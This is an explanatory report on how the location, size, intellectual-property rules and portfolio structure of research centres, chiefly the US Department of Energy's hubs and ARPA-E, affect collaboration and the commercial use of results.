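Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, divided the costs of collaboration into search costs and execution costs. Search costs come from finding a partner. Execution costs come from doing the work together, which includes arranging meetings, checking progress and explaining complicated things. A centre's planners need to know which is larger, because researchers need to be together only until they have met if the hard part is finding a partner, but until they finish if the hard part is the work itself.

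### Two studies that show a cause

Comparing how often neighbours and distant colleagues collaborate is a misleading test of whether proximity helps, because scientists who want to work together try to get offices near each other. On the Jussieu university campus in Paris, pairs of laboratories in the same building were once 2.75 times as likely to collaborate as other pairs, but some may have been neighbours because they already collaborated.

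After the French government banned asbestos in public buildings, the laboratories at Jussieu in Paris moved in five waves between 1997 and 2014 while a public body cleaned the site. They often had short notice and little say in where they went, so Catalini used the moves as a natural experiment. He matched 39,527 publications from 1980 to 2010 to each laboratory's location at the time. The moves brought 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248 pairs. He compared each pair before and after its move, using the other pairs to account for general changes over time.

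Sharing a building made a pair 3.5 times as likely to collaborate, though only 0.4 percent of all pairs worked together in any given year. Moving a pair apart had no significant effect on whether they collaborated, so who works with whom seems to depend on how hard it is to find a partner.

The effort needed to carry out a joint project seems to affect the quality of the work. Among pairs that collaborated, those that had moved close together were 1.36 times as likely to publish a paper in the most cited quarter. Some evidence suggests they also produced more weak papers, perhaps because a project with a neighbour takes so little effort that researchers try it even when the idea is poor. The topics of neighbouring laboratories became more alike, while those of separated laboratories became less alike. This convergence helps a centre with one problem to solve but is a drawback for a funder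 who wants several independent approaches.

Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, tested the effect of a single meeting. In early 2012 Harvard offered $800,000 in grants for medical imaging research and required applicants to attend one of three evening events. The organizers randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of about 30 to 40 people, who spent 90 minutes presenting and discussing their ideas. Everyone later received a booklet with all the participants' posters and contact details, so the main advantage of being in the same room was the chance to talk.

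Pairs of researchers from the same room applied for a grant together in 0.28 percent of cases, compared with 0.16 percent for other pairs. That is 75 percent more, or 12 extra joint applications per 10,000 pairs. The result was statistically significant at the 5 or 10 percent level, depending on the model, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that sharing a room had about a third of the effect of working in the same hospital.

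The two studies differ on who gains most. In Paris, the effect came mainly from laboratories in distant fields, which would otherwise have had trouble finding each other, while at Harvard it was strongest for people in the same clinical area. A hub that brings together chemists, physicists and engineers would gain more if the Paris result applies to it.

Both studies show a causal effect, but they are about scientists who choose their own partners. A hub's director has already found the partners and given them a common project, so the difficulty of finding collaborators should matter less inside a hub than on a campus. For a hub, it matters more whether distance slows people down once they are on the same team.

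### Does distance hurt a team that already exists?

The evidence here is weaker, because it consists of correlations. *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007) examined 491 research projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects with more universities produced fewer results, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. They also did less to coordinate, for example by dividing up responsibilities or passing knowledge between investigators, and this statistically explained the weaker results. Larger groups of universities may have taken on harder problems, so the study doesn't prove that distance caused the weaker results. It does suggest that better coordination can make up for some of the distance, and that costs less than constructing a shared building.

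The largest study is Lin, Frey and Wu's *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2022), published in *Nature* in 2023. It covers 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. Lin, Frey and Wu called a team remote if its members were in more than one city, and scored its work on the disruption index, which runs from −1 to 1.

The index depends on how later papers cite a given paper. Some cite it without the older works it drew on, some cite both, and some cite only the older works. The index is the number in the first group minus the number in the second, divided by the total of all three. If 40 later papers cite only the paper, 10 cite both and 50 cite only the older works, the index is (40 − 10) / 100, or 0.3. A positive score is supposed to mean that the paper displaced earlier work, and a negative score that it developed earlier work.

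The share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from 28 percent for teams in one city to 22 percent for teams more than 600 kilometres apart. Most of this gap disappeared when Lin and colleagues adjusted for differences in field, period, team size and authors. The adjusted share fell from 20.4 to 19.5 percent for papers and from 58.2 to 56.5 percent for patents. If distance causes this drop, it leads to about one fewer disruptive paper in every hundred published.

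Their findings on who does what are more useful to someone planning a centre. They collected 89,575 author statements of what each person contributed to papers in four journals. The same scientist helped to conceive the research 63 percent of the time in a local team but only 51 percent in a remote one, while the chance of performing experiments hardly changed. In remote teams, a scientist with few citations was also much less likely to conceive the work jointly with a highly cited one, a gap that local teams didn't have. This too is a correlation, since a scientist may join a distant project because it needs one technical job done. And because "local" meant the same city, the study doesn't show whether one building is better than several across town.

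The pandemic forced many more people to work remotely. Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, analysed 1.6 million preprints (papers posted before formal publication). Co-authors were much further apart after 2021. First-year citations to preprints unrelated to COVID-19 rose until 2020 and then began to fall. But the pandemic also closed laboratories and changed what scientists worked on, so a before-and-after comparison can't show that remote work caused the fall. Lin and colleagues had found, by contrast, that papers by distant teams collected more citations over five years.

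Moving to a new workplace doesn't seem to change the quality of a scientist's research much either. According to *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026), professors who changed universities published about as much as their earlier record would predict, and their work was about as novel and as often cited. Their collaborations changed more, but they had begun working with new partners several years before they moved.

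The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have twice reviewed the research on scientific teams. Their newer review, *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025), found that much of the advice given to these teams rests on research about teams in general, such as those in companies, and that few studies look at scientists specifically. It also found that teams that cross disciplines, organizations or geographic distances often do better, perhaps because they can recruit the best person for each job wherever that person lives. This is the strongest argument for a spread-out hub, though the evidence is again a correlation.

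### Are large teams worse at new ideas?

A hub is also a large team, which might be a handicap wherever its members sit. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) measured the disruption index for more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. The version that *Nature* published in 2019 covered 65 million, according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019). As teams grew from one member to fifty, the disruption of their papers fell by 70 percent. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same authors in teams of different sizes and controlled for subject. This makes it less likely that large teams are less disruptive only because they attract a different kind of scientist, but the result is still a correlation because authors choose their teams.

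In October 2026, Huang and Xie challenged this finding in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They pointed out that larger teams cite more references. The longer a paper's reference list, the more likely a later author is to happen to cite something on it, which lowers the paper's score regardless of its merits. When they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as long as those of single authors, larger teams scored higher instead of lower. They also devised a new index that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. On that measure, larger teams were more disruptive in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s.

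Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied within the month that the new index is the faulty one. Suppose N later papers cite a paper, a of them also cite one of its references, and b papers cite that reference but not the paper. The score against that reference is (N − 2a) / (N + b), which is negative only if a is more than half of N. A reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper therefore cannot produce a negative score. Most of a famous paper's references have far fewer citations than it does, so its average score is nearly always positive. Of 511 Nobel Prize-winning papers, 107 had a negative score on the old index, and 106 of those had a positive score on the new one.

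They also found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, larger teams were still more likely to score in the lowest 5 percent. That supports the claim that large teams do more work that consolidates existing ideas. It does not show that they produce fewer breakthroughs, since a group can be overrepresented at both ends of the scale, as Nobel papers are. The dispute is therefore still open, and it weakens the finding on distance, which uses the old index. The finding that remote scientists do less of the conceiving uses neither index.

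If Wu and colleagues are right that small teams do more disruptive research than large ones, that matters little for a hub with an engineering target, because its job is to develop known science into something that works. It would be a stronger objection to a hub that does only basic research. Even then, a funder might gain little by dividing the money, because Wu and colleagues found that small teams were no more disruptive than large ones among papers whose authors thanked major government agencies for funding.

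### How the centres arranged their work

The Energy Department never settled how close a hub's members had to be, and the hubs' arrangements differed widely.

JCAP, the first solar-fuels hub, came close to Chu's idea, though its two main sites, at Caltech and near Berkeley Lab, were about 350 miles apart. A new building for solar-fuel research, named after Chu, opened at Berkeley Lab in May 2015, only four months before the hub's first term ended. The hub's twelve-week search for new catalysts is the best argument for keeping its specialists together, because samples had to pass between several groups. But its leaders still had to add teams that worked across its projects, so sharing a site had evidently not been enough to connect them.

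CASL, the reactor simulation hub, could work largely through a virtual office because its product was software. Programmers in different states can run the same test problem, compare the answer with the same measurements from the Watts Bar plant and find the same error, so they can correct each other quickly.

The buildings hub at the Philadelphia Navy Yard had many partners nearby, but that could not make up for a target its staff had no power to reach.

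JCESR, the first battery hub, had about 18 member institutions. After the 2018 renewal, its team of more than 150 people held the first full programme meeting of the new term and, according to JCESR, concluded that there is "no replacement for direct human interaction". The hub expected the meeting to help for several months and said that personal relationships from the first five years were letting it move faster. A hub will naturally praise its meetings in its own news items, but the account fits Catalini's finding that partners who already know each other can keep working together at a distance.

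Much of JCESR's work could also be shared easily between sites. Its modellers, for example, could send their shortlist of materials to a laboratory anywhere. Keeping so many institutions informed was harder, since 18 institutions make 153 possible pairs, while the six that began the CHASE solar-fuels hub make only 15. The earlier National Academies review, from 2015, suggested that leaders could give some tasks to semi-independent units at each site, so that people did not have to be in constant electronic contact. The National Academies reprinted this suggestion in 2025. The 2015 review also recommended that funders ask applicants for a plan of how they would work together.

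The EFRCs are networks too, but much smaller. The first ones had about 18 senior researchers each, few enough to meet in one room. Some of their difficulties would remain even in a single building. For example, a university director may have to coordinate a national laboratory that the department pays separately. Cummings lists differences between institutions in what they count towards promotion, which journals they value and when their staff have to teach.

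Meetings are the obvious substitute for a shared building, and the National Academies recommended in 2025 that funders treat travel, meetings and team-building as allowable costs. In 2013, the department's auditors criticized the buildings hub and CASL for spending on meals at meetings, although the meals took up little more than a thousandth of each hub's funding. Auditors have good reason to check such spending, but a director who cuts back on meetings to avoid criticism may do the hub more harm than the savings are worth.

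### Which tasks gain from one place?

Working in one place probably helps researchers most when they are deciding what to work on. Scientists conceive fewer projects together when they are far apart, and a short meeting can start a partnership that would not otherwise have formed. Junior researchers may especially benefit, because in remote teams they tend to get technical tasks while senior people choose the direction.

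Building one device from parts made by different specialists should also go faster in one place, because the specialists can see a fault and handle the part that caused it. The catalyst search at JCAP supports this, but it is a single case with no comparison.

Work on an expensive instrument has to happen where the instrument is, but access alone may add little. According to *Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures* (2026), visiting teams at large shared facilities were more likely to produce novel research when the facility's scientists co-led the project. When those scientists only supported the visitors, the chance of a novel result was 35.9 percent, the same as for visitors working without them. Facility scientists may choose to co-lead the most promising projects, so the correlation doesn't show that co-leading causes novelty. Still, a centre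 that buys an expensive instrument should probably also pay its operators to do research.

Software, simulation and computer screening of materials gain less from having researchers in one place, provided that everyone agrees on the tests. Field trials, such as the buildings hub's retrofits, have to happen where the buildings are. Partners who have worked together before can also manage at a distance, at least for a while.

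A centre can therefore get much of the benefit without a permanent building if its members spend time together while choosing the problem and forming teams, and then meet regularly. Regular meetings matter because separated laboratories can drift apart in their research, as those in Paris did even though they went on collaborating. That drift would be a serious problem for a centre with a single mission. The case for a permanent building is strongest when a hub has to make a device, and weakest when its product is software.

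## What did companies get from the centres, and who owned the inventions?

Companies that joined the centres got an early look at results, some influence over the research and the chance to negotiate licences. They rarely got exclusive rights in advance. Each institution usually owned what its own staff invented, so most centres wrote rules to spare companies from negotiating with every member. There is little evidence that these rules got technology to market faster.

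### Who owns an invention made with federal money?

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, nonprofit organizations and small businesses keep the inventions they make with federal money. National laboratories can do the same under their operating contracts. Laws from 1954 and 1974 give large companies' federally funded inventions to the government unless the Department of Energy waives the claim, according to the department's *Advance Class Waiver of Patent Rights for Technology Developed Under Subcontracts*, which covers the critical materials hub.

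For the hubs, the department waived its claim to inventions in advance, usually on two conditions. A large company had to pay at least 20 percent of the cost of its part of the work, and it had to make any resulting products substantially in the United States. The government also kept a licence to use each invention, and "march-in" rights that let it step in if the owner made no reasonable effort to use the invention.

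These laws can split the rights to a single device among many owners. If fifteen institutions each invent one part of a battery, a company that wants to build it may need fifteen licences, and the owner of any essential part can block the product or demand a high price. At JCAP, the first solar-fuels hub, Nathan Lewis's group at Caltech applied for patents on protective coatings and whole fuel generators, while Peidong Yang of Berkeley Lab and his colleagues patented a nanowire mesh for making solar fuels.

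Companies also worry about the patents and software they already own, known as background intellectual property. CESMII's *Intellectual Property Management Plan Guidance* (2005) lists several options for research teams. Members can keep all rights to this property, tell each other what they own, or license it to the team as far as the joint work requires.

### The battery hub's patent pool

JCESR, the first battery hub, had its members sign an intellectual property plan before they applied for the money. The hub described the plan in the Department of Energy's *DOE Industrial Consortia Initiative Case Study*, written about two years after it opened:

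- The members settled who would own an invention before anyone made it.
- They pooled the inventions that came out of the hub's research and also contributed some of their background patents, which the hub called a novel feature.
- Argonne licensed the pool for everyone, so a company had one office to deal with.
- Industrial members got no automatic exclusive rights, and companies outside the hub could apply for licences too.

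A council with a representative from each institution handled disagreements and advised on how to commercialize the results.

JCESR had four industrial partners, which took part in the research and sat on its governance committee. Dow, Applied Materials and Johnson Controls were companies, and Clean Energy Trust was a nonprofit that put the hub in touch with entrepreneurs and investors. The hub also had affiliates, which could join in research where appropriate but had no say in running it. It had 45 affiliates at the launch in January 2013 and more than 80 about two years later, including venture capitalists, trade associations and EFRCs as well as companies.

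This arrangement was fair to taxpayers but gave manufacturers only a weak reason to invest. A company that helped develop a new electrolyte might have to compete with a rival that licensed it from Argonne. The company's advantage was mostly what it had learned by seeing which ideas worked and helping define the prototypes.

In May 2022, Argonne National Laboratory's *Center Advancing Beyond Lithium Battery Technologies Generates 30-plus Patents for Licensing* advertised the hub's patents to companies. Three start-ups had come out of the hub's work by then, but the list does not show how much demand there was for the remaining patents.

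### Different rules for software, solar fuels and plants

| Centre | Who owned an invention | How companies got licences | What a large company had to do to own its inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCESR (batteries) | Settled in a plan before the award | From Argonne, for the whole pool | Obtain a waiver |
| CASL (reactor simulation) | The member that made it | From one lead institution, non-exclusively | Pay 20 percent |
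| JCAP (solar fuels) | The member that made it | Under a plan that the department required | Pay 20 percent and manufacture in the US |
| BioEnergy Science Center | The member that made it | With help from a council of the partners' licensing staff | Obtain a waiver |
| Critical materials hub | The member that made it | Under a plan that team members sign | Pay 20 percent and manufacture in the US |

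CASL's main product was software, so copyright mattered more than patents. According to the Department of Energy's *Class Waiver of U.S. and Foreign Patent Rights in Inventions*, one or more companies would let the other members study their existing programs, and the members would then write new code. The department considered these companies essential to the project, so it let them own what they wrote. It dropped the rule about American manufacturing because one or two people, or a machine, can copy software, so copying it in the United States would create hardly any jobs.

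A large company could do basic research at JCAP without sharing the cost. But under the Department of Energy's *Advance Class Waiver of Patent Rights for Technology*, a company that did so had no right to the waiver and would have had to petition for its own. The hub's industrial programme ran through Caltech's technology transfer office. JCAP lists 21 patents and applications, ten of them granted, but names no company that licensed any. The hub had offered one application back to the department, which institutions generally do when they no longer want to pursue a patent.

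Companies probably gained more from JCAP's methods and former staff. *Final Science Report of the Joint Center for Artificial Photosynthesis (JCAP)* (Amashukeli, Atwater and colleagues) describes standard catalyst tests that journals now routinely expect and a public database of materials experiments. It also reports that hundreds of JCAP's researchers moved to companies such as 3M, Dow and Intel. That figure seems high, because the report lists only about 250 people trained, more than 45 of whom took faculty jobs.

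In August 2007, two months after choosing the Bioenergy Research Centers, the department drafted *Principles to Guide Bioenergy Research Center (BRC) Intellectual Property Negotiations* (2007), which required each centre to have a plan for publishing its results and transferring its technology quickly. At the BioEnergy Science Center, led by Oak Ridge, members kept their own inventions but had to share their technical data. One of the center's subcontracts also required the member to share data with the department's other bioenergy centres, under a nondisclosure agreement if the member wanted one.

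According to the Department of Energy, DuPont planned to join the Oak Ridge centre and test the centre's improved plants in its own process for making ethanol from corn stalks and leaves. Such tests could show a company whether a laboratory's crop was useful in its factory process, but DowDuPont later stopped making cellulosic ethanol.

### How long it took to license the reactor software

The history of VERA, CASL's simulation software, shows how long it can take to go from agreeing on rules to selling a licence.

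- **February 2010:** Oak Ridge submitted the team's proposal, which already had a single institution licensing everyone's work.
- **May 2010:** The department chose the team. The members later agreed that each would own its inventions and could copyright its code.
- **March 2015:** Los Alamos National Laboratory, a founding partner, announced an agreement between the institutions that gave outside users one contact, at Oak Ridge's contractor. R&D World's *Boosting light-water reactor research* (2015) carried the news.
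- **2019:** CASL issued its first commercial licence.

A Los Alamos official called the 2015 agreement "the culmination of a lengthy effort on the part of all the code authors" in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Los Alamos Boosts Light-Water Reactor Research With Advanced Modeling And Simulation Technology*. Turning a principle in the proposal into a working arrangement therefore took about five years.

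The negotiations account for only part of the nine years, because the software was unfinished for much of that time and still had to pass its quality audits. The agreement simplified access to programs with several owners, though one Los Alamos program was still available only for research.

### The hub closest to industry

The Critical Materials Institute opened at Ames Laboratory in Iowa in 2013, with up to $120 million over five years. It studies rare earths, which are used in magnets, lighting and electronics. Its seven founding companies included General Electric and Molycorp, a rare-earth mining company. The institute aimed to improve recycling, extract lithium from brines and invent substitute materials for existing products. Companies already bought and sold these materials, so the hub, unlike JCAP, did not have to wait for a new industry.

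Ames Laboratory's *CMI Membership* describes three ways to take part:

- **Team members** do research under a subcontract or help to pay for it. They agree to specific deliverables and sign both a nondisclosure agreement and the intellectual property plan.
- **Affiliates** pay a "modest fee" that depends on the type of organization. They hear about results and can comment on the research.
- **Sponsored research partners** use the hub's people and equipment for projects of their own, under a separate contract.

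Early members of the Critical Materials Institute heard about new technologies and could get options to license them, according to *U.S. Department of Energy's Critical Materials Institute offers membership program*. The benefits depended on the level of membership. The Department of Energy's *Critical Materials Institute Gains Ten Industrial and Research Affiliates* (2016) announced that the hub had gained ten affiliates at once in April 2016.

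Newswise reported that the hub had nine patent applications and one commercial licence after two years. Ames Laboratory later counted 17 patents and ten licensed technologies. The hub has since licensed a rare-earth processing method to the company Principal Mineral, according to Ames National Laboratory's *CMI technology for rare earth processing licensed to Principal Mineral*.

Ten licences are a good result for a young hub, but a licence only allows a company to use a technology, and these counts do not show how many of the ten led to production. Ames called the path to commercial use an "often long and twisting road" and brought in Decision Frameworks, a Houston company, to help the hub plan it.

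The Department of Energy renewed the hub for a third phase at up to $30 million a year for five years, more than twice what either new battery hub can receive. The department counted 36 industry members and 15 universities at the renewal.

Only one of the seven founding companies, OLI Systems, was among the 15 industry team members in a 2024 version of Ames National Laboratory's *CMI Partners*. The others may have left because their projects ended, or because they closed or changed owners, so the turnover does not prove that they were disappointed. Whatever the reason, a hub with industrial partners has to keep recruiting new ones.

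The desalination hub, NAWI, works under the same manufacturing office. It develops ways to get affordable fresh water from unconventional sources, and the Department of Energy expects companies to join its research and later deploy the technology. The same law applies, so a large equipment maker needs a waiver to own what its staff invent there. The department's overview lists no fees, licences or products for NAWI, so its record with industry can't be compared with the critical materials hub's. NAWI also opened six years later, so it would be unfair to expect as many licences from it yet.

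### Complaints about the arrangements

Slow agreements are the best-documented complaint. Companies that paid for research at the national laboratories once had to apply for patent waivers case by case. The Department of Energy later admitted that this process was cumbersome and made companies reluctant to fund research there. In 1982 it approved a class waiver, which let a whole group of sponsors own inventions without applying individually, and the hubs' waivers apply the same idea. The fossil energy office has gone further, with a waiver since fiscal 2022 that covers large American companies in its funding competitions and renews automatically every year, according to the Department of Energy's *Class Waiver of Patent Rights to Inventions* (2021).

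Class waivers remove a delay between a company and the government but not the delays among a centre's members. A paper published by NCFAP, an agricultural policy centre, called patents and licensing "somewhat troublesome" in consortia that combine federal laboratories, companies and universities. The typical dispute arises when a university works as a company's subcontractor, because the company helps pay for the research but the university can own what it invents.

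JCESR dealt with this by finishing the negotiations before applying. They are no easier at that stage, but everyone has a deadline, and a team that can't agree on ownership finds out before it takes public money.

Companies can also **join mainly to watch**. An affiliate that pays little and does no research may only want to know whether a new technology threatens its business. Centres can reasonably accept such affiliates because they spread the results and may become partners later, but their presence makes the number of affiliates poor evidence of industrial commitment. JCESR tracked attendance at affiliate events, which measures interest rather than use. The 20 percent payment is a better test, since a company that has spent its own money has a reason to want a usable result.

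The third complaint concerns **publication**. Academic scientists need papers, but in most countries an inventor who publishes before applying for a patent can lose the right to one. The centres usually file first and publish afterwards, and JCESR promised to publish its basic findings in the open literature while licensing its patents. The centres' thousands of papers suggest that secrecy did not stop publication in general, but the total doesn't show how many papers partners delayed.

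At the Joint BioEnergy Institute, a research committee decided which inventions were worth the cost of a patent, according to the Department of Energy (2015). This stopped the centre from paying to patent everything, but an invention the committee turned down needed another sponsor.

### Did shared rules speed up commercial use?

JCESR claimed that its plan allowed "more rapid dissemination of technology to the market", but its case study does not report how long any licence took. JCESR measured cooperation by counting conference calls, meetings and finished prototypes. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Implications of Alternative Intellectual Property Rights Management Approaches* described the bioenergy centres' rules as a departure from past practice that the department might copy if the rules succeeded. The department did require similar plans from the hubs, but it has not published a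 comparison of centres with and without them.

The available counts do not favour pooling inventions. The bioenergy centres, where members kept their own inventions, had signed 361 licences and options by July 2025, though they had far more time and money than any hub. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board found that 24 projects at ARPA-E, which has no common pool, had produced spin-off companies by February 2014. That is about one for every $38 million the agency had awarded, compared with one for every $80 million at JCESR over its whole life.

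ARPA-E could reach this result more easily because it chose projects partly for their commercial promise and gave 38 percent of its project money to small businesses in 2013. Start-ups are also a loose measure, since they may never sell anything. The comparison still suggests that having a company ready to use the research matters more than having one office to license it. The critical materials hub had such companies from the beginning, while CASL's single licensing office opened to outside users four years before its first commercial sale.

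## When does one large centre beat many separate projects?

According to economic theory, one large centre works best when success needs several parts that have to fit together, while separate projects work best when any one success would be enough and the projects fail for different reasons. No published study seems to have tested this by comparing the Energy Department's hubs with ARPA-E, which funds separate projects. ARPA-E has produced more spin-off companies per dollar than the first battery hub, but the two had different jobs, so that doesn't settle which arrangement is better.

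### Why pay several teams to try the same thing?

The classic argument for separate projects comes from Richard Nelson, an economist at RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), he argued that the most efficient way to develop a weapon may be to fund several competing projects in the early stages, while each is still cheap. He thought this made most sense when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes for a small fraction of the total cost.

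*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through a numerical example from Nelson's 1961 article on the subject. A prototype of a new fighter plane costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40 percent chance that the design is good and needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The table shows the average result of each strategy.

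| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

The second prototype costs another $10 million, but it cuts the chance of having to finish a poor design from 60 percent to 36 percent, which saves $12 million on average. Two prototypes are therefore cheaper and faster than one. If each month of delay costs $1 million, as Nelson assumed, three are better than two.

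The last row comes from Scherer, who pointed out that Nelson had left out the option of building one prototype, testing it, and starting another only if the first disappoints. This is the cheapest strategy in the table but also the slowest, so the right choice depends on how much the funder values speed.

Scherer's own calculations covered projects that each had only a 1 percent chance of success, which he compared to early tests of possible drugs. Splitting the trials into two rounds was much more profitable than running them all at once, because an early success makes the second round unnecessary. A third or fourth round added little. In one case, the best single-round plan had 108 trials and a 66 percent chance of at least one success, while the best two-round plan had up to 174 trials and an 83 percent chance.

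Scherer also found that a funder should back more projects when success is more valuable or less likely. Returns from innovation are very uneven, which strengthens the case for spreading the money. In the studies he cites, the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48 and 93 percent of all profits, so a funder with only two or three projects will probably miss the most valuable ones.

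### What a large centre can do that separate teams can't

The best argument for a single centre is that some goals need several parts that work together. In a solar-fuel device, the best liquid for one reaction can spoil another, so a catalyst team and a fuel team with separate awards could both meet every milestone and still not produce a working device. A hub director can tell one team to accept a worse catalyst if that makes the whole device work better.

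Shared equipment is a weaker argument for a large centre. A hub can buy a $10 million instrument that a team with $3 million can't. But the department already runs x-ray and neutron sources that thousands of outside scientists use, so a funder can share expensive equipment without putting its users in one organization. A hub has an advantage only if its researchers need to keep rebuilding the equipment for their own purposes.

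A centre's members also have less reason to hide their failures from each other. A start-up that learns that a promising material doesn't work gains nothing by telling its rivals, so they may spend years finding out for themselves. Separate teams are also likely to choose the same approaches because, according to *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, many of the possible ways to attack a scientific problem are public knowledge. Some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* uses a probability model to show that competing firms may do too much of it.

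A public funder can avoid part of this problem because it chooses the projects. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the agency considers whether the projects it selects take varied enough approaches. A funder can also require teams to report what failed, although companies will resist telling competitors.

Scherer warned, however, that when a single organization runs all the trials and favours certain broad approaches, the trials tend to overlap and are worth less. The first battery hub ruled out lithium-ion for all its teams, so when lithium-ion prices collapsed, every team was working on a competing technology.

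A large organization can reduce the risk of choosing the wrong method by running competing projects itself. In 1942 the leaders of the atomic bomb programme did not know how best to make the material for a bomb, so they backed five methods, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. The ranking of the five changed several times. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but the programme cancelled its centrifuge plant less than a year later. A hub with $25 million a year can afford far fewer parallel attempts.

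### A worked example

In this invented example, a department has $120 million, about what the Energy Department offered each of its first hubs over five years. It can pay for one hub or for 40 separate projects at $3 million each.

| Case | Calculation | Chance that the separate projects succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 40 projects would be enough, and each has a 3 percent chance | 1 − 0.97⁴⁰ | 70 percent |
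| The same, but a common obstacle blocks all 40 half the time | ½ × (1 − 0.94⁴⁰) | 46 percent |
| Success needs four different parts, with ten projects on each at 10 percent | (1 − 0.9¹⁰)⁴ | 18 percent |

When the projects are independent, as in the top row, almost all of them fail, yet the department will probably get what it wants. A hub would need a 70 percent chance of solving the whole problem to do as well, which is a lot to ask of any research team.

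Stopping weak projects early improves the portfolio further. Suppose each team spends $1 million on a first test, and the department gives the remaining $2 million only to the best quarter. The average project then costs $1.5 million, so the same budget covers 80 projects instead of 40. If the test never stops a project that would have worked, the chance of at least one success rises to 91 percent. If it wrongly stops half of them, the advantage disappears.

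ARPA-E had cancelled only about 4 percent of its projects by early 2014, and at that rate the savings would fund very few extra ones. According to the National Academies, its programme directors also change milestones and redirect teams without cancelling projects. Those changes may matter more than the cancellations.

In the second row, the projects share a common obstacle. Each has a 6 percent chance of success if the obstacle is absent and none if it is present, so the average is still 3 percent. The department can't tell this portfolio from the first by looking at the projects one at a time. Adding projects barely helps, because eighty would have a 50 percent chance of at least one success and no number could raise that chance further.

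When many projects face the same obstacle, it makes sense to spend some of the money on overcoming it. JCAP, the first solar-fuels hub, did something like this with its anti-corrosion coating. A hub's director can assign people to a shared problem, while a team with a three-year award has good reason to work around it. A hub does not automatically do better, though, since the same obstacle can block it too.

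The third row covers research with four parts that must fit together. Each part has a 65 percent chance that at least one of its ten projects will succeed, so all four parts succeed only 18 percent of the time. A hub working on the same four parts does better if coordination raises each part's chance above 65 percent.

This comparison assumes that the department spends all the money at once. If it instead started five projects on each part and kept half the budget for whichever parts were still missing, the chance of getting all four would double to 37 percent, and the hub would need a 78 percent chance of success on each part to match that. But the comparison also assumes that parts from separate teams will fit together. If a complete set fits only half the time, the 37 percent drops back to 18, and the hub again needs only about 65 percent on each part.

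A hub can be the better choice even if it is more likely to fail than succeed. If a hub has four independent parts, each with an 80 percent chance of success, it would deliver all four only 41 percent of the time. One missed target, such as the battery hub's, is therefore weak evidence that a hub was the wrong choice.

The example suggests that before choosing, a funder should ask whether one success would be enough, and whether the projects, if they all failed, would probably fail for the same reason. At the start of a research programme, a funder can only guess at the answers, and one who wrongly assumes that the projects would fail for different reasons will badly overestimate what a portfolio can do.

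### What the evidence shows

The best comparisons of energy research institutions mostly describe how governments set them up. Diaz Anadon compared China, the United Kingdom and the United States in *Missions-oriented RD&D Institutions in Energy Between 2000 and 2010*, and found that their programmes differed in whether the government coordinated them, how far companies helped to design and run them, and whether each institution had one mission or several. These distinctions are useful, and the last two also separate the reactor simulation hub from the buildings hub, but they don't show which design produces more for the same money.

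There are also few designs to compare. *Energy innovation funding and institutions in major economies* covers eight economies from 2000 to 2018 and finds that governments created new institutions but "experimented only marginally" with new ways of getting technology from the laboratory to the market.

The National Academies' 2017 review of ARPA-E's early years found that about half of the projects had published results in peer-reviewed journals, 13 percent had obtained patents, and a quarter of the teams or technologies had received further funding. Comparing ARPA-E with other uses of federal money was outside the review's scope, and the committee said the available data made this infeasible. The review did compare the papers and patents from ARPA-E's awards with those from the Office of Science and the energy efficiency office, though the committee acknowledged that the three had different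 missions.

*Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy* (Goldstein and Narayanamurti, 2017) makes a similar comparison using nearly 4,000 awards from 2010 to 2015. The odds that an award would lead to both a paper and a patent were at least five times higher at ARPA-E than for similar awards elsewhere in the department. This is good evidence that an agency can pursue science and invention in the same project, but it provides little evidence about hubs. Most of the awards went to businesses and universities, while national laboratories, which led several of the hubs, receive their money through their own contracts.

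*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020), the best-known study of ARPA-E's start-ups and also led by Anna Goldstein, compared 25 companies that won awards in 2010 with more than 1,200 other young clean-technology companies. The ARPA-E companies later filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar firms. They were no more likely to survive, be bought or sell shares to the public, and they did not raise significantly more venture capital, though 25 companies are too few to rule out a real difference. They did better on all these measures than promising applicants that ARPA-E had turned down. The study can't show whether ARPA-E made its companies more inventive or was good at picking inventive ones.

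Goldstein said in a statement published by the University of Cambridge that ARPA "is not a one-size-fits-all solution" and that there was no evidence it would work well as a general fund for science and technology.

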